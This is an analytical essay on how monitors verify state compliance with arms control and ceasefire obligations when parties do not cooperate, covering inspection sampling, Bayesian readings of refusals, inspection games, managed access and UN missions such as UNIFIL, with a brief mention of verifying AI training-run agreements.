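# Verifying state compliance without agreed scope or host cooperation

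## What does verification mean, and what do agreed scope and cooperation add to it?

Verification, in arms control and peacekeeping, means finding out whether a state or an armed group keeps an obligation. Governments have mostly done this by agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other how many missiles they had and where, and then let inspectors come and count. Nearly all governments without nuclear weapons report their nuclear material to international inspectors, who measure it. But some monitors have to check parties that never agreed to be checked, or that agreed and then obstructed the work. The United Nations Security Council imposed weapons inspections on Iraq in 1991, and peacekeepers often watch ceasefire lines that one side would rather keep out of sight. The same problem may arise with artificial intelligence. An article in War on the Rocks, an American outlet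 on security policy, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large AI training runs in advance, and it assumes that both governments want such an agreement. Without that assumption, it is much less clear what a monitor could establish, because that depends on what a party's agreement and help contribute to verification.

### From collecting information to acting on it

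A panel of government experts reporting through the United Nations (2007) defined verification as collecting, collating and analysing information in order to judge whether a party complies with its obligations. The panel accepted that those obligations could come from treaties, looser arrangements or Security Council decisions. This definition was broader than that of a 1990 UN study, which tied verification to specific agreements. That study's successor for the United Nations (1995) had already extended the idea to any commitment that a party undertakes and then wants others to verify. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts to further consider nuclear disarmament verification issues* (2023) noted that there was no internationally agreed definition of nuclear disarmament verification, and adopted a working definition that rests on "agreed technologies, methodologies and procedures".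 Under that definition, checking a party against its will would hardly count as verification.

The 2007 definition suits imposed monitors better, but it combines two activities that can be done separately. Monitoring means collecting information about what a party does. Verification, in the narrower sense, means judging from that information whether the party keeps a stated obligation. Governments then decide whether to treat a finding as a breach, since the United Nations panel left the ultimate responsibility for assessing compliance with the states party to an agreement. Governments also handle enforcement, which can range from a request for clarification to sanctions or force.

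Suppose a ceasefire requires an armed group to keep heavy guns out of a strip fifteen kilometres wide, and a monitoring mission flies a drone over the strip every day.

- Monitoring fails if fog or jamming keeps the drone on the ground. Nobody reports a gun, and a careless reader of the mission's log may take the silence for compliance.
- Verification fails if the drone photographs a long shape under a tarpaulin and the analysts cannot tell whether it is a howitzer or an irrigation pipe.
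- The political judgement fails if the analysts identify a howitzer beyond doubt, and the governments behind the ceasefire accept a thin story about a crew that misread its map, because peace talks open on Monday. (Sometimes the story will be true. The 2007 panel distinguished inadvertent from deliberate violations, and recommended advice and help for the inadvertent kind.)
- Enforcement fails if the governments call the howitzer a deliberate breach and then cannot agree on a penalty.

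A monitor answers for the first two steps only. It can do both perfectly and still leave the gun where it is.

### What scope and cooperation each supply

Agreed scope is what the monitored party has agreed to let others check. In the artillery case, it starts with a definition of a violation. If the ceasefire text bans "heavy weapons" without defining them, a photograph of a mortar cannot establish a violation, because the group can reply that a mortar is not heavy. Scope also includes a list of places (the depots where the guns should now be, the map with the line on it) and rules of access, such as how much notice inspectors give, what they may photograph and who goes with them. These rules also protect the host. Under managed access, inspectors work within agreed limits that prevent them from seeing unrelated secrets, and the United Nations panel advised governments to rehearse such visits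 at their sensitive sites.

Negotiators can disagree about scope even when they share a goal. Some members of the 2023 United Nations group wanted nuclear disarmament verification to focus on fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that a bomb needs. Others wanted it to cover warheads and delivery systems too.

Host cooperation is the practical help that the party then gives inspectors. The most valuable part is probably the baseline declaration, a first full statement of what the party holds and where. If the armed group declares forty guns and inspectors find forty in the depots, the count matches the declaration and they can recount next month. Without a declaration, inspectors who find forty guns have no declared total to compare them with. Inspectors can also check the declared figure against past records, such as maintenance logs or fuel receipts, and interviews with crews can explain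 gaps in the logs. The party can help inspectors move safely by providing escorts, flight clearances and maps of minefields. Without these, a mission may never reach the depots.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors' work depends on whether a site has been declared. At declared nuclear sites, they check accounts, confirm the layout of buildings and keep the material under surveillance. To find undeclared sites, they depend on tips from national intelligence agencies and on their own limited information, and they can ask to visit only after that.

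An outside body can set much of the scope by itself. For example, the Security Council banned Iraq from having ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, but it still needed Iraq to list its missiles. A mandate, the decision that creates a monitor and states its powers, can therefore replace agreed scope to a fair extent, while host cooperation has only partial substitutes.

### Grades of consent

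Consent comes in degrees, and the degree affects what a monitor has to work with.

| Grade of consent | What the party has accepted | What the monitor can usually count on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freely negotiated treaty | The obligation and the means of checking it | Declarations, agreed visits, remote observation | The US–Soviet treaty of 1987 on intermediate-range missiles |
| Acceptance under threat | Both, on paper, to avoid something worse | Access while the pressure lasts; declarations of uncertain honesty | Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991 |
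| Mandate with access refused or obstructed | Little, or less than it first promised | Partial visits, samples, witnesses who have left | The team that set out to identify users of chemical weapons in Syria, which the Assad government kept out |
| Observation from outside only | No entry, whatever else it has promised | Satellites, seismometers, intercepted signals, public sources | The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 |

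The last row shows that a state can consent to a rule without consenting to inspection. The parties to the 1963 treaty freely accepted its ban on certain nuclear tests, but none of them let in an inspector. Cases also move between rows, sometimes within weeks, when a government that signed under pressure begins to test how much obstruction it can get away with.

### Where the right to check comes from

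Ordinary international law gives outsiders very little basis for verifying a state's arms. Marauhn (1992), in *The Implementation of Disarmament and Arms Control Obligations Imposed upon Iraq*, cites the International Court of Justice's Nicaragua judgment that no rules limit a sovereign state's armaments except those the state has accepted. When a state joins a treaty, it consents at once to the obligation and to any right of entry that comes with it. The strength of that right varies. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for short-notice inspections anywhere, with no right of refusal. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, may call for a special inspection of an undeclared site, but the United Nations panel noted that in practice it would need the state's consent to carry one out.

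According to UN Peacekeeping's *Principles of peacekeeping*, UN peacekeeping missions deploy with the consent of the main parties to a conflict, which gives them the political and physical freedom to do their work. Without that consent, a mission risks becoming a party to the conflict and drifting towards enforcement. The United Nations' *Principles of UN Peacekeeping* (2026), a training text, still puts consent first, ahead of impartiality and the rule that force be used only to defend the mission and its mandate. An observer who meets a roadblock will therefore normally turn round and report it. Relying on the main parties' consent also leaves a gap, because a splinter faction that never consented may hold the road.

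Chapter VII of the UN Charter is the exception to the need for consent, because it lets the Security Council impose binding measures on a state once the Council has found a threat to the peace. In resolution 687 of April 1991, the Council used this power to order Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear weapons capability. According to Marauhn, this was the first time the Council had dealt with the development and stockpiling of weapons, and Iraq had previously had no legal duty to destroy some of these arsenals.

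Lawyers could object that the UN Charter lists the measures the Security Council may take, and that disarming a state after a war has ended is not among them. Marauhn found no evidence that the drafters meant the list to be closed, and he pointed out that the International Court of Justice presumes UN action to be lawful when it serves one of the organisation's stated purposes. He had more doubts about the permanent ban on new weapons and its long-term monitoring, and he held that any such order must be proportionate. His argument relies heavily on the invasion of Kuwait, so it would be weaker if applied to a state that had not attacked anyone.

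Even a binding order relies largely on the state that receives it to carry it out. The Council required Iraq to declare its weapons and agree to urgent inspections on its territory, so Iraqi officials still had to write the declarations and let the inspectors in. The inspectors' legal status and immunities depended on an agreement with Baghdad, which took long and sometimes difficult negotiations. In August 1991, little more than four months after the first resolution, the Council condemned Iraq for failing to cooperate.

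A Chapter VII order changes the legal meaning of a refusal. A government may lawfully turn away an inspector it never agreed to receive, but under such an order the refusal violates its duty to cooperate. The violation does not establish whether there is a weapon at the site.

### Proving a violation and certifying compliance

To prove a violation, a monitor needs one well-documented case and a clear enough rule. In the artillery example, one howitzer in the strip is enough. To certify compliance, the monitor needs good grounds for believing that there is no howitzer anywhere in the strip, including in barns that nobody has opened. Nuclear inspectors distinguish between the correctness and the completeness of a declaration. They can test correctness by going to the listed places and measuring, but completeness concerns places that are not on the list.

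Baker found that the IAEA's older system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. In each case, though, the state abandoned the programme or others discovered it before it produced a weapon. The stronger arrangements that followed have had no known major failure, but they have faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating.

A lack of cooperation therefore hinders certification more than proof. A hostile host may find it hard to stop an outsider from photographing a gun on an open road, but can easily keep him from checking that there is no gun in a barn. Proof is also difficult when it is unclear whether an activity breaks the rule. The United Nations panel conceded that some violations, especially those involving equipment with both civilian and military uses, may be impossible to detect or to confirm as illicit. For example, a sharp satellite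 image of a factory may not show what the factory is for.

Certification means that the remaining doubt is small enough to accept, never that there is none. Whether it is small enough depends partly on the detection probability, which is the chance that a monitor finds a violation if there is one. The 2007 panel wanted monitors to detect violations before they threatened the core security purpose of an agreement. This standard tolerates small violations, so someone has to decide which violations count as small.

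### Three inspections or seven

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union faced a simple version of that decision in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious events on Soviet territory each year. The Soviet Union offered at most three inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven.

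For the Soviet side, the number of inspections had no technical meaning. Soviet negotiators held that instruments outside a country's borders were adequate, according to ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomatic history. Premier Nikita Khrushchev regarded more than three visits as amounting to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In January 1963 he wrote to President Kennedy that inspection was in general unnecessary and that he was offering two or three a year only to reach agreement. The passage appears in a note to Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963).

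The American number had a stronger basis in seismology, but it also changed. Washington had once insisted on twelve to twenty inspections, and by late 1962 it spoke of eight to ten. The State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963) records that on 6 February William Foster, the head of the US disarmament agency, told John McCone, the director of the CIA, that he expected 40 or 50 unidentified events a year and that intelligence might explain up to half of them. Official policy was ten inspections, but Foster said he could accept six. Twelve days later, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963), Defense Secretary Robert McNamara assumed about 60 events and thought that six, or eight to ten, inspections would be enough to rule out a significant test. McCone was unconvinced because he believed the Soviets could spread a useful series of tests over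 several locations and escape detection altogether.

Everyone was prepared to accept considerable doubt. If intelligence cut Foster's list to between 20 and 25 events, seven inspections would reach roughly a third of them and three would reach about one in seven. Neither would be enough to certify that no test had taken place. Foster put the smallest explosion that the system could reliably detect at one kiloton in granite and ten to twenty in tuff, a soft volcanic rock, and inspections could not help with an event that no instrument had detected. He defended the lower number of inspections by arguing that the Soviets might hide one test or a few, but not a series long enough to matter. In the estimate that he and McCone discussed, a new fusion weapon would need six or eight tests to reach even limited effectiveness.

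War on the Rocks describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept. That seems right, though the American number needs a qualification because better seismology had improved the analysis of suspicious events. Officials could see from the technical evidence that more inspections would leave less doubt, but the evidence didn't establish how many were enough, and people with the same estimates settled on different numbers.

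The dispute over scope went beyond the number of inspections. Kennedy and Khrushchev had corresponded about how inspectors would travel to a site and whether they could visit regions that rarely have earthquakes. In April, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, described an impasse in a joint letter, preserved in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). Moscow wanted to fix the quota before the rules of inspection, while the West wanted to settle most of the rules first. The Western order made some sense, since seven visits under tight restrictions could be less useful than three with freedom to look around.

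The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the 15 July meeting records that Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The American and British envoys did not argue, and turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which needed no inspectors. The three governments signed it on 5 August. They had dealt with the doubt over underground tests by leaving them out of the treaty. That month American officials began to prepare a new series of underground tests with higher yields.

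## What do a clean inspection and a refusal each prove?

In 1963, American and Soviet negotiators could not agree on how many inspections were enough. With a fixed list of sites, inspectors can at least calculate how much doubt a given number of visits removes. A refusal is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on how often a state with nothing to hide would also refuse.

### Thirty visits to two hundred sites

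Suppose a state has 200 sites where it could break an agreement, and it is breaking the agreement at four of them. Inspectors pick 30 sites at random, visit them all, and always recognise a violation when they see one. (The numbers here, and in the later calculations about sites, refusals and penalties, are inventions. They show how the reasoning works and describe no real state.)

The inspectors leave 170 of the 200 sites unvisited, so the chance that they miss the first violating site is 170 in 200. If they miss it, the chance that they also miss the second is 169 in 199, then 168 in 198 for the third and 167 in 197 for the fourth. Multiplying these gives a probability of about 0.52 that they miss all four, so the probability of detection is about 48%.

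To have a 90% chance of detecting the cheating, the inspectors would have to visit 87 sites. If the state were cheating at only one site, 30 visits would find it 15% of the time, and the inspectors would need 180 visits for a 90% chance. If it were cheating at 20 sites, 30 visits would catch it about 97% of the time. Random visits are likely to expose widespread cheating but can easily miss a single hidden workshop, which may be all a violator needs.

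Now suppose the host bars 20 of the 200 sites. If all four violations are among them, the detection probability is zero even if the inspectors visit all the other 180. But if the host chose the 20 for reasons unrelated to the violations, 30 random visits among the rest still have about a 48% chance of finding a violation. The harm depends on why the host barred those sites, which inspectors seldom know. An inspector who considers the two explanations equally likely would estimate the detection probability at about 24%.

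Game theorists noticed this weakness early. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), a memorandum for the American research organisation RAND, considered an inspected party that tampers with the population from which the inspector draws his sample. A host can do this openly by barring sites, or secretly by leaving a site off its declaration. In the second case, inspectors might sample carefully from a list of 200 sites that should contain 201.

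Defence planners have used sampling calculations for real weapons. Berinati and Henry (1980) compared sampling methods for verification inspections connected with the MX, a planned American nuclear missile, in *A Comparison of the Characteristics of Three Sampling Schemes*.

### What a clean result is worth

To estimate how likely it is that a state is cheating after it passes an inspection, a government needs both the detection probability, here 48%, and a prior, which is its estimate from before the inspection. It then updates the prior with Bayes' rule. Suppose the prior is 30%. Out of 1,000 states in this position, 300 would be violating and 700 complying. All 700 compliers pass the inspection, and so do about 156 of the violators, because the 30 visits miss them. Of the 856 states that pass, 156, or about 18%, are violating.

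The clean result therefore lowers the estimate from 30% to 18%, which is useful, but few governments would certify compliance on that basis. Three clean rounds, each with a fresh random draw, lower it to about 6% if the violator moves nothing between rounds. If any violation would certainly be at the barred sites, a clean result elsewhere leaves the estimate at 30%.

A reported violation is much more informative, although inspectors also make mistakes. If they wrongly reported a violation in 5% of complying states, the same group of 1,000 would produce 35 false reports and 144 true ones. About 80% of reported violations would then be real, so inspectors need a second sample or a document before they accuse a state.

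### What a refusal is worth

How strongly a state's refusal to admit any inspectors suggests a violation depends on how often compliant states also refuse. Suppose 300 of 1,000 states are violating, and 90% of violators refuse. If 60% of compliant states refuse too, the refusing states include 270 violators and 420 compliers, and the chance that a refusing state is violating rises only from 30% to about 39%. If just 10% of compliant states refuse, there are 70 of them and 270 violators, and the chance rises to about 79%.

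| Compliers who refuse | Chance of a violation after a refusal | Chance of a violation once the state admits inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 39% | 10% |
| 30% | 56% | 6% |
| 10% | 79% | 5% |

In every row, violators refuse 90% of the time and the prior is 30%. When compliers refuse just as often as violators, a refusal carries no information at all. The right-hand column shows that whenever a refusal counts against a state, opening the door has to count in its favour, before anyone has looked inside. With compliers refusing 60% of the time, admission lowers the estimate to 10%, and a clean result from 30 visits then lowers it to about 5%. (The earlier figure of 18% gave the state no credit for letting the inspectors in.)

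The prior matters too. Suppose two governments both believe that only 10% of compliers refuse. One that starts with a 5% probability that the state is cheating should end up at about 32% after a refusal, while one that starts at 30% should end up at 79%. They can agree on what happened at the gate and still disagree about whether the state is probably cheating.

Nobody has measured these refusal rates. The cases are few, and in many of them it never became clear whether the state was in violation. The rates also depend on how governments interpret refusals. If governments treated every refusal as proof of guilt, a violator facing 30 random visits might admit the inspectors and accept a 52% chance of passing. The calculation can't establish whether a state that refuses is guilty, but it does show that a dispute over a refusal should focus on how often an innocent state would also have refused.

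### When inspection deters

A government's decision whether to cheat may depend partly on whether it expects to be caught, though the examples so far have treated its conduct as settled before the inspectors arrive. Game theorists study this decision in inspection games, where an inspector with limited resources faces a party that might profit from breaking a rule.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the basic condition for deterrence. Let a state gain *g* from a violation that nobody detects, lose *p* if it is caught, and get zero if it complies. With a detection probability of *D*, it can expect (1 − *D*)*g* − *Dp* from violating. This is no better than complying when

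*D* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *p*).

If the gain from a violation is 10 and the penalty is 30, a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the penalty is only 5, the chance must be 67%. If four of 200 sites contain violations, inspectors would need 14 random visits in the first case and 48 in the second. A weaker penalty therefore requires more access, which an uncooperative host withholds.

Penalties may also be smaller in practice than on paper. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act seriously on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If governments impose a penalty of 30 only one time in six, the average penalty is 5. A caught violator would then lose 5 on average, assuming it always forfeits what it gained. But if the violator keeps its gain of 10 whenever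 governments do nothing, it ends up about 3 better off on average than if it had complied, so even certain detection would not deter it.

Detection also has to come in time. *Timely inspection and deterrence* adds a critical time to the game, which is the longest inspectors can take to find a violation if the agreement is to serve its purpose. For example, if a state needs only until June to complete a violation, even a perfect inspection in December is of little use.

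The timing of visits creates a further problem when the inspected party can count them. Dresher analysed a game of this kind, which von Stengel (2014) later generalised in *Recursive Inspection Games*. With two months, one inspection, and a penalty equal to the gain from cheating, the formula gives a probability of one third for inspecting in the first month. The inspector does better to save the visit more often than not, because once he has used it, the other side can cheat safely in the second month. The Soviet offer of two or three inspections a year would have had the same weakness, since after the last one, no inspection could have deterred an underground test until the following January.

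An inspector can gain by committing to a random schedule if the inspected party knows of the commitment. As von Stengel recounts, the mathematician Michael Maschler showed in the 1960s that the inspected party then acts legally for as long as inspections remain. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, call this inspector leadership and argue that it fits inspection naturally.

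False alarms make commitment even more valuable. In Avenhaus's model, they harm both sides, so an inspector who expected the state to comply would rather not inspect, and a state that foresaw this would be tempted to cheat. Full compliance therefore cannot be stable when the inspector is free to skip the inspection. It becomes stable if he always inspects and credibly announces in advance how sensitive his alarm will be.

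A mandate can put such a commitment in writing, but an imposed monitor will still struggle to make it credible if the host's guards decide which gates open, because the monitor then can't guarantee its schedule of visits.

*Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) models an inspector who does not know whether a state will always violate, will always comply, or would violate unless deterred. If the deterrable kind is likely enough, the inspector should set the alarm threshold to deter it. Otherwise, the inspector should judge the evidence by Bayes' rule. When compliance is very likely from the start, it can be best not to verify, because there is little cheating to find and false accusations also do damage.

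Officials and political scientists often object that these models assume a state might break a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that the only way to show that compliance is in a state's interest is to work out what the state would get from cheating.

### Why a complying state might refuse

The rate at which compliant states refuse inspection matters most for interpreting a refusal. That rate would be close to zero if inspectors could see only violations, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why it may be much higher. Access that reassures one side can also show it how to attack a base or how little ammunition the other side has stored, so a state that is keeping every promise may still have good reason to keep inspectors out.

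In their model, one state can arm in secret and another offers it a better settlement of their disputes for as long as it doesn't. The first state keeps the deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the new weapon, and τ is the chance that the other side detects work that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which makes it the most the monitoring side can offer as a reward. *G* is how much better off a cheat is newly armed than caught and punished, *k* is the cost of the work, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the cheat's expected profit. The logic is the same as in the inspection game, with a lost reward in place of a penalty.

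This condition sets a minimum for τ. If satellites and spies are enough to reach it, the two sides can make a deal without inspections. If they aren't, the arming state has to open up. There is then also a maximum, because at some level of openness the monitoring side learns so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a deal with inspections is possible only when the minimum is below the maximum. If openness revealed only compliance, there would be no maximum, and in their model a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the two sides could agree on as much access as they needed.

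The best evidence that a state may resist inspection to hide weakness rather than weapons comes from British government papers of the early 1930s. France wanted inspections to verify any limits on land and air forces, and Britain resisted. The Admiralty warned the Cabinet in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers also feared that once the French saw the shortages, they would stop believing Britain's promise to defend them against Germany.

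Large warships were easier to monitor because they took years to build, usually in the open. The Admiralty was confident it would hear about any new battleship before long. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 therefore limited such ships without inspections.

American officials had similar worries during the Cold War. The CIA noted in a 1951 report that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but would also expose more American secrets. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of missile facilities, but its own policymakers eventually decided they could not accept them.

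Coe and Vaynman also apply the argument to Iraq, where they say Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors because he feared for his regime, and to Iran, whose military bases could become targets. Even if they are wrong about those cases, a state can have this motive without a negotiated treaty. A Security Council resolution can make a refusal illegal, but it does not change what inspectors would see at the site.

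### Which activities make refusal more likely

The risk in opening a site depends on what goes on there. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) divides this risk into two variables. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military use from its civilian use. A battleship does not look like a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Where the two uses look alike, inspectors need closer access. The second is how far the technology is integrated into the rest of the armed forces and the economy. Nuclear material sits in a few isolated places, so an inspector who visits them learns little about tanks or aircraft. Drones are widespread, so an inspector who checks a drone factory for banned models may also learn about many permitted ones.

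| Military use | Integration | Example | What governments managed to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Low | Long-range missiles from about 1970 | Limits that satellites could check |
| Hard to distinguish | Low | Nuclear material | Close inspection of a narrow range of activities |
| Easy to distinguish | High | Warships, combat aircraft | Limits without inspection, or with inspection restricted by place and time |
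| Hard to distinguish | High | Anti-satellite weapons, cyber weapons, drones | Almost nothing |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 military technologies, which yielded 29 cases because some technologies changed category over time. Five cases fell into what they call the dead zone, where military use is hard to distinguish from civilian use and integration is high. The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. They expect artificial intelligence to fall into the dead zone too.

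A state that complies with an agreement can still be unable to prove it, as the talks on anti-satellite weapons show. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In the talks of 1978 and 1979, the Soviets repeatedly asked to add the American Space Shuttle to the list of banned weapons. The Americans insisted that they would not use it as a weapon, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. Inspection might have settled the matter, but in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information disclosed by inspection could create an unacceptable risk. Further talks also failed.

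In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would use nuclear safeguards visits to civil plants for industrial espionage. But they also saw that inspection would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack. A refusal from a state in that position would have been a bad sign, because it had little to lose and a good deal to gain from inspection.

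The two variables can therefore be used to estimate how often a complying state would refuse inspection of a particular site, even without good statistics. Barring inspectors from an isolated civilian reactor is stronger evidence of a violation than barring them from an air force headquarters. But that also makes the headquarters a good place to hide something, which is partly why a clever violator would choose it.

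### How far the evidence goes

The evidence for these arguments is stronger for Britain than for the Soviet Union. British ministers were writing secret memoranda to each other, and had little reason to invent a shameful weakness in them. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that internal Soviet discussions are harder to find, and for the early Cold War they cite occasional public statements. These are weaker evidence, because a government that was hiding weapons would also have complained of espionage. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the three settings they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of those arms races, but not how much of the spending was caused by fear of inspection.

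Vaynman and Volpe classified the technologies themselves, using a published codebook, but they already knew which negotiations had failed. Only two of their 29 cases combine easy distinction with low integration. They treated at least five cases as neutral because they could not separate the effect of technology from other causes. The pattern is plausible, and the negotiating records support it in the cases Vaynman and Volpe describe at length, but it is too imprecise to give a refusal rate.

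Vaynman and Volpe's account partly disagrees with Coe and Vaynman's, although Vaynman co-wrote both. An American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, but limits on long-range missiles succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles had changed, because the Soviet Union had moved them into silos that looked nothing like its space-launch pads. By 1971 American intelligence could easily tell silos from launch pads. Both changes probably helped, and either would have reduced the need to ask for access.

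Other scholars doubt that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its rivals want to upset it. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, says that one must ask whether adversaries will negotiate before asking how to enforce what they sign. According to Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, Washington and Moscow used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance of the international system. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) adds that governments have pursued arms control to gain an advantage, including in the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

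Coe and Vaynman have a partial answer. In their model, two states that want opposite things can both gain by reaching the settlement an arms race would have led to, without paying for the arms race. But this requires that the two sides can divide what they are disputing and that the monitoring side can afford the reward. If a government wants something its rival will never concede even in part, better inspections will not produce a deal.

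Which of these explanations is right makes little difference to how a refusal should be interpreted. A complying state that refuses out of pride, or to bargain for something else, raises the refusal rate among compliers just as much as one that is protecting its secrets. The remedy depends heavily on the explanation, though, because inspectors can offer to protect secrets but can do very little about pride.

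There is also evidence that states can often tolerate the exposure. Baker notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A general appeal to national security therefore does not explain every refusal. A host that refuses should be able to say, at least in outline, what an inspector might learn at the site that would harm the host.

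### Changing what a refusal means

Managed access is usually presented as a concession that protects the host's unrelated secrets, but it also makes a refusal more informative. Suppose inspectors estimate a 30% chance that a state is in violation, and that 90% of violators and 60% of compliers would refuse an unrestricted visit. A refusal would raise the estimate to 39%. Now suppose the inspectors offer a procedure that hides everything except the evidence they need. If only 10% of compliers refuse this offer and violators still refuse 90% of the time, a refusal raises the estimate from 30% to 79%. Inspectors who expect a refusal therefore have good reason to offer managed access first and to keep a record of the offer.

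The treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how this can work. After the proposal for inspections anywhere failed, the United States narrowed its demands in 1986 to intrusive inspections with access to one missile production facility. It also devised a sensor to show whether a missile leaving the plant was banned, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles made there. American officials understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, and judged that risk acceptable.

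The Soviet side also changed its mind. According to Coe and Vaynman, its political leaders came to believe that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence. Inspectors might embarrass the generals but would hardly change the balance of power. The two governments signed the treaty in 1987.

If restrictions on inspectors make the agreed procedure likely to miss most violations, a violator has little reason to refuse it. Suppose violators refuse only 20% of the time, compliers still refuse 10% of the time, and a visit detects a violation 10% of the time. A refusal then raises the estimated probability of a violation from 30% to about 46%, well short of 79%. If the state admits the inspectors and they find nothing, the estimate falls only to about 26%. The procedure has to remove the complier's reason to refuse while preserving the violator's,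 which is as much an engineering problem as a diplomatic one.

The host must also believe that the limits will hold. Governments can use a third party that reports only whether the state complies, but Coe and Vaynman warn that the monitoring side may fear the third party will keep quiet about cheating, and the host may fear that its adversary's spies have joined the team. War on the Rocks proposes a stricter requirement called filterability. The system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the host should be able to check for itself what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Data that looks harmless today may reveal more to someone with better tools in ten years.

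A penalty for refusing inspection also makes more sense once a host can comply without losing too much. In the inspection game, a violator that keeps everyone out gains 10, minus whatever it loses by refusing, so the penalty must be at least 10 to remove that gain. But a complying state whose secrets are worth 20 would accept that penalty and still refuse, and governments would be punishing it for protecting itself. If managed access reduces the value of the secrets it would expose from 20 to 5, the same state does better to admit inspectors.

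## What have peacekeeping and ceasefire monitors established when parties obstructed them?

Managed access works between governments that have time to negotiate a procedure. Ceasefire monitors usually meet refusal on the road, from a soldier or villager who tells them to turn back. They must then decide what to report about a place they never reached. The four missions below worked, or will have to work, under these conditions.

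| Mission | What it had to check | Who consented | Who obstructed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIFIL, the UN force in southern Lebanon, since 1978 | From 2006, a ceasefire and a zone free of weapons outside state control | Lebanon and Israel. Hezbollah, the armed movement backed by Iran, had ministers in the Lebanese cabinet that accepted the terms | Hezbollah and its supporters, at times the Lebanese army, and Israeli forces |
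| UNMEE, the UN mission in Ethiopia and Eritrea, 2000–2008 | A ceasefire and a buffer zone 25 kilometres wide inside Eritrea | Both governments | Mainly Eritrea |
| The monitoring mission of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) in Ukraine, 2014–2022 | The security situation, then a ceasefire and the withdrawal of heavy weapons | All 57 OSCE states, including Ukraine and Russia | Mainly the Russian-backed armed groups in Donetsk and Luhansk |
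| The International Stabilization Force for Gaza, authorised in November 2025 | The demilitarisation of Gaza, among other tasks | Israel, for a small pilot. Hamas has accepted a disarmament plan that Israel rejects | Not yet deployed in early December 2026 |

In the three missions that deployed, a government's consent did not guarantee access, because sometimes another group controlled the road or the government changed its mind.

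### From a patrol to a finding

A ceasefire monitor's work runs through six steps, and a party can interfere with each of them.

1. Patrols drive or walk through the area. A party can block the road, mine it, or leave a request for safe passage unanswered.
2. Observation posts watch from fixed positions, helped by radar and cameras. A party can keep the observers in their bunkers by firing nearby, and it can smash the cameras.
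3. Each side complains about the other's violations, often to a joint committee. A party can stop attending, or send more complaints than anyone can check.
4. Investigators visit the site, measure craters, collect fragments and question witnesses. A party can defeat them by delay alone, since a gun can be gone within the hour.
5. The investigators then attribute the violation, which means deciding who was responsible. They may need firing logs or unit positions that only the suspected party has.
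6. The mission reports, either publicly or in confidence. A party can dispute the finding or, if it has a vote in the parent organisation, help to close the mission.

Investigations in Lebanon in 2026 show how far the later steps can get during a war. Heavy fighting between Israel and Hezbollah resumed on 2 March, and by 20 June four incidents had killed seven peacekeepers. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 1701 (2006)* (July 2026), a regular report to the Security Council, describes what investigators found.

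The investigators were most confident about an explosion that killed two peacekeepers inside a UN position on 29 March. From the impact site and the fragments, they identified a 120-millimetre round that an Israeli tank had fired from the east. A tripwire bomb killed two more peacekeepers the next day, and the investigators judged from the place, the device and the circumstances that Hezbollah had most likely planted it. They presumed that Hezbollah was responsible for the gunfire that killed two members of a patrol on 18 April, but Hezbollah denied this. They had not yet determined who caused the explosion that killed a seventh peacekeeper on 3 June.

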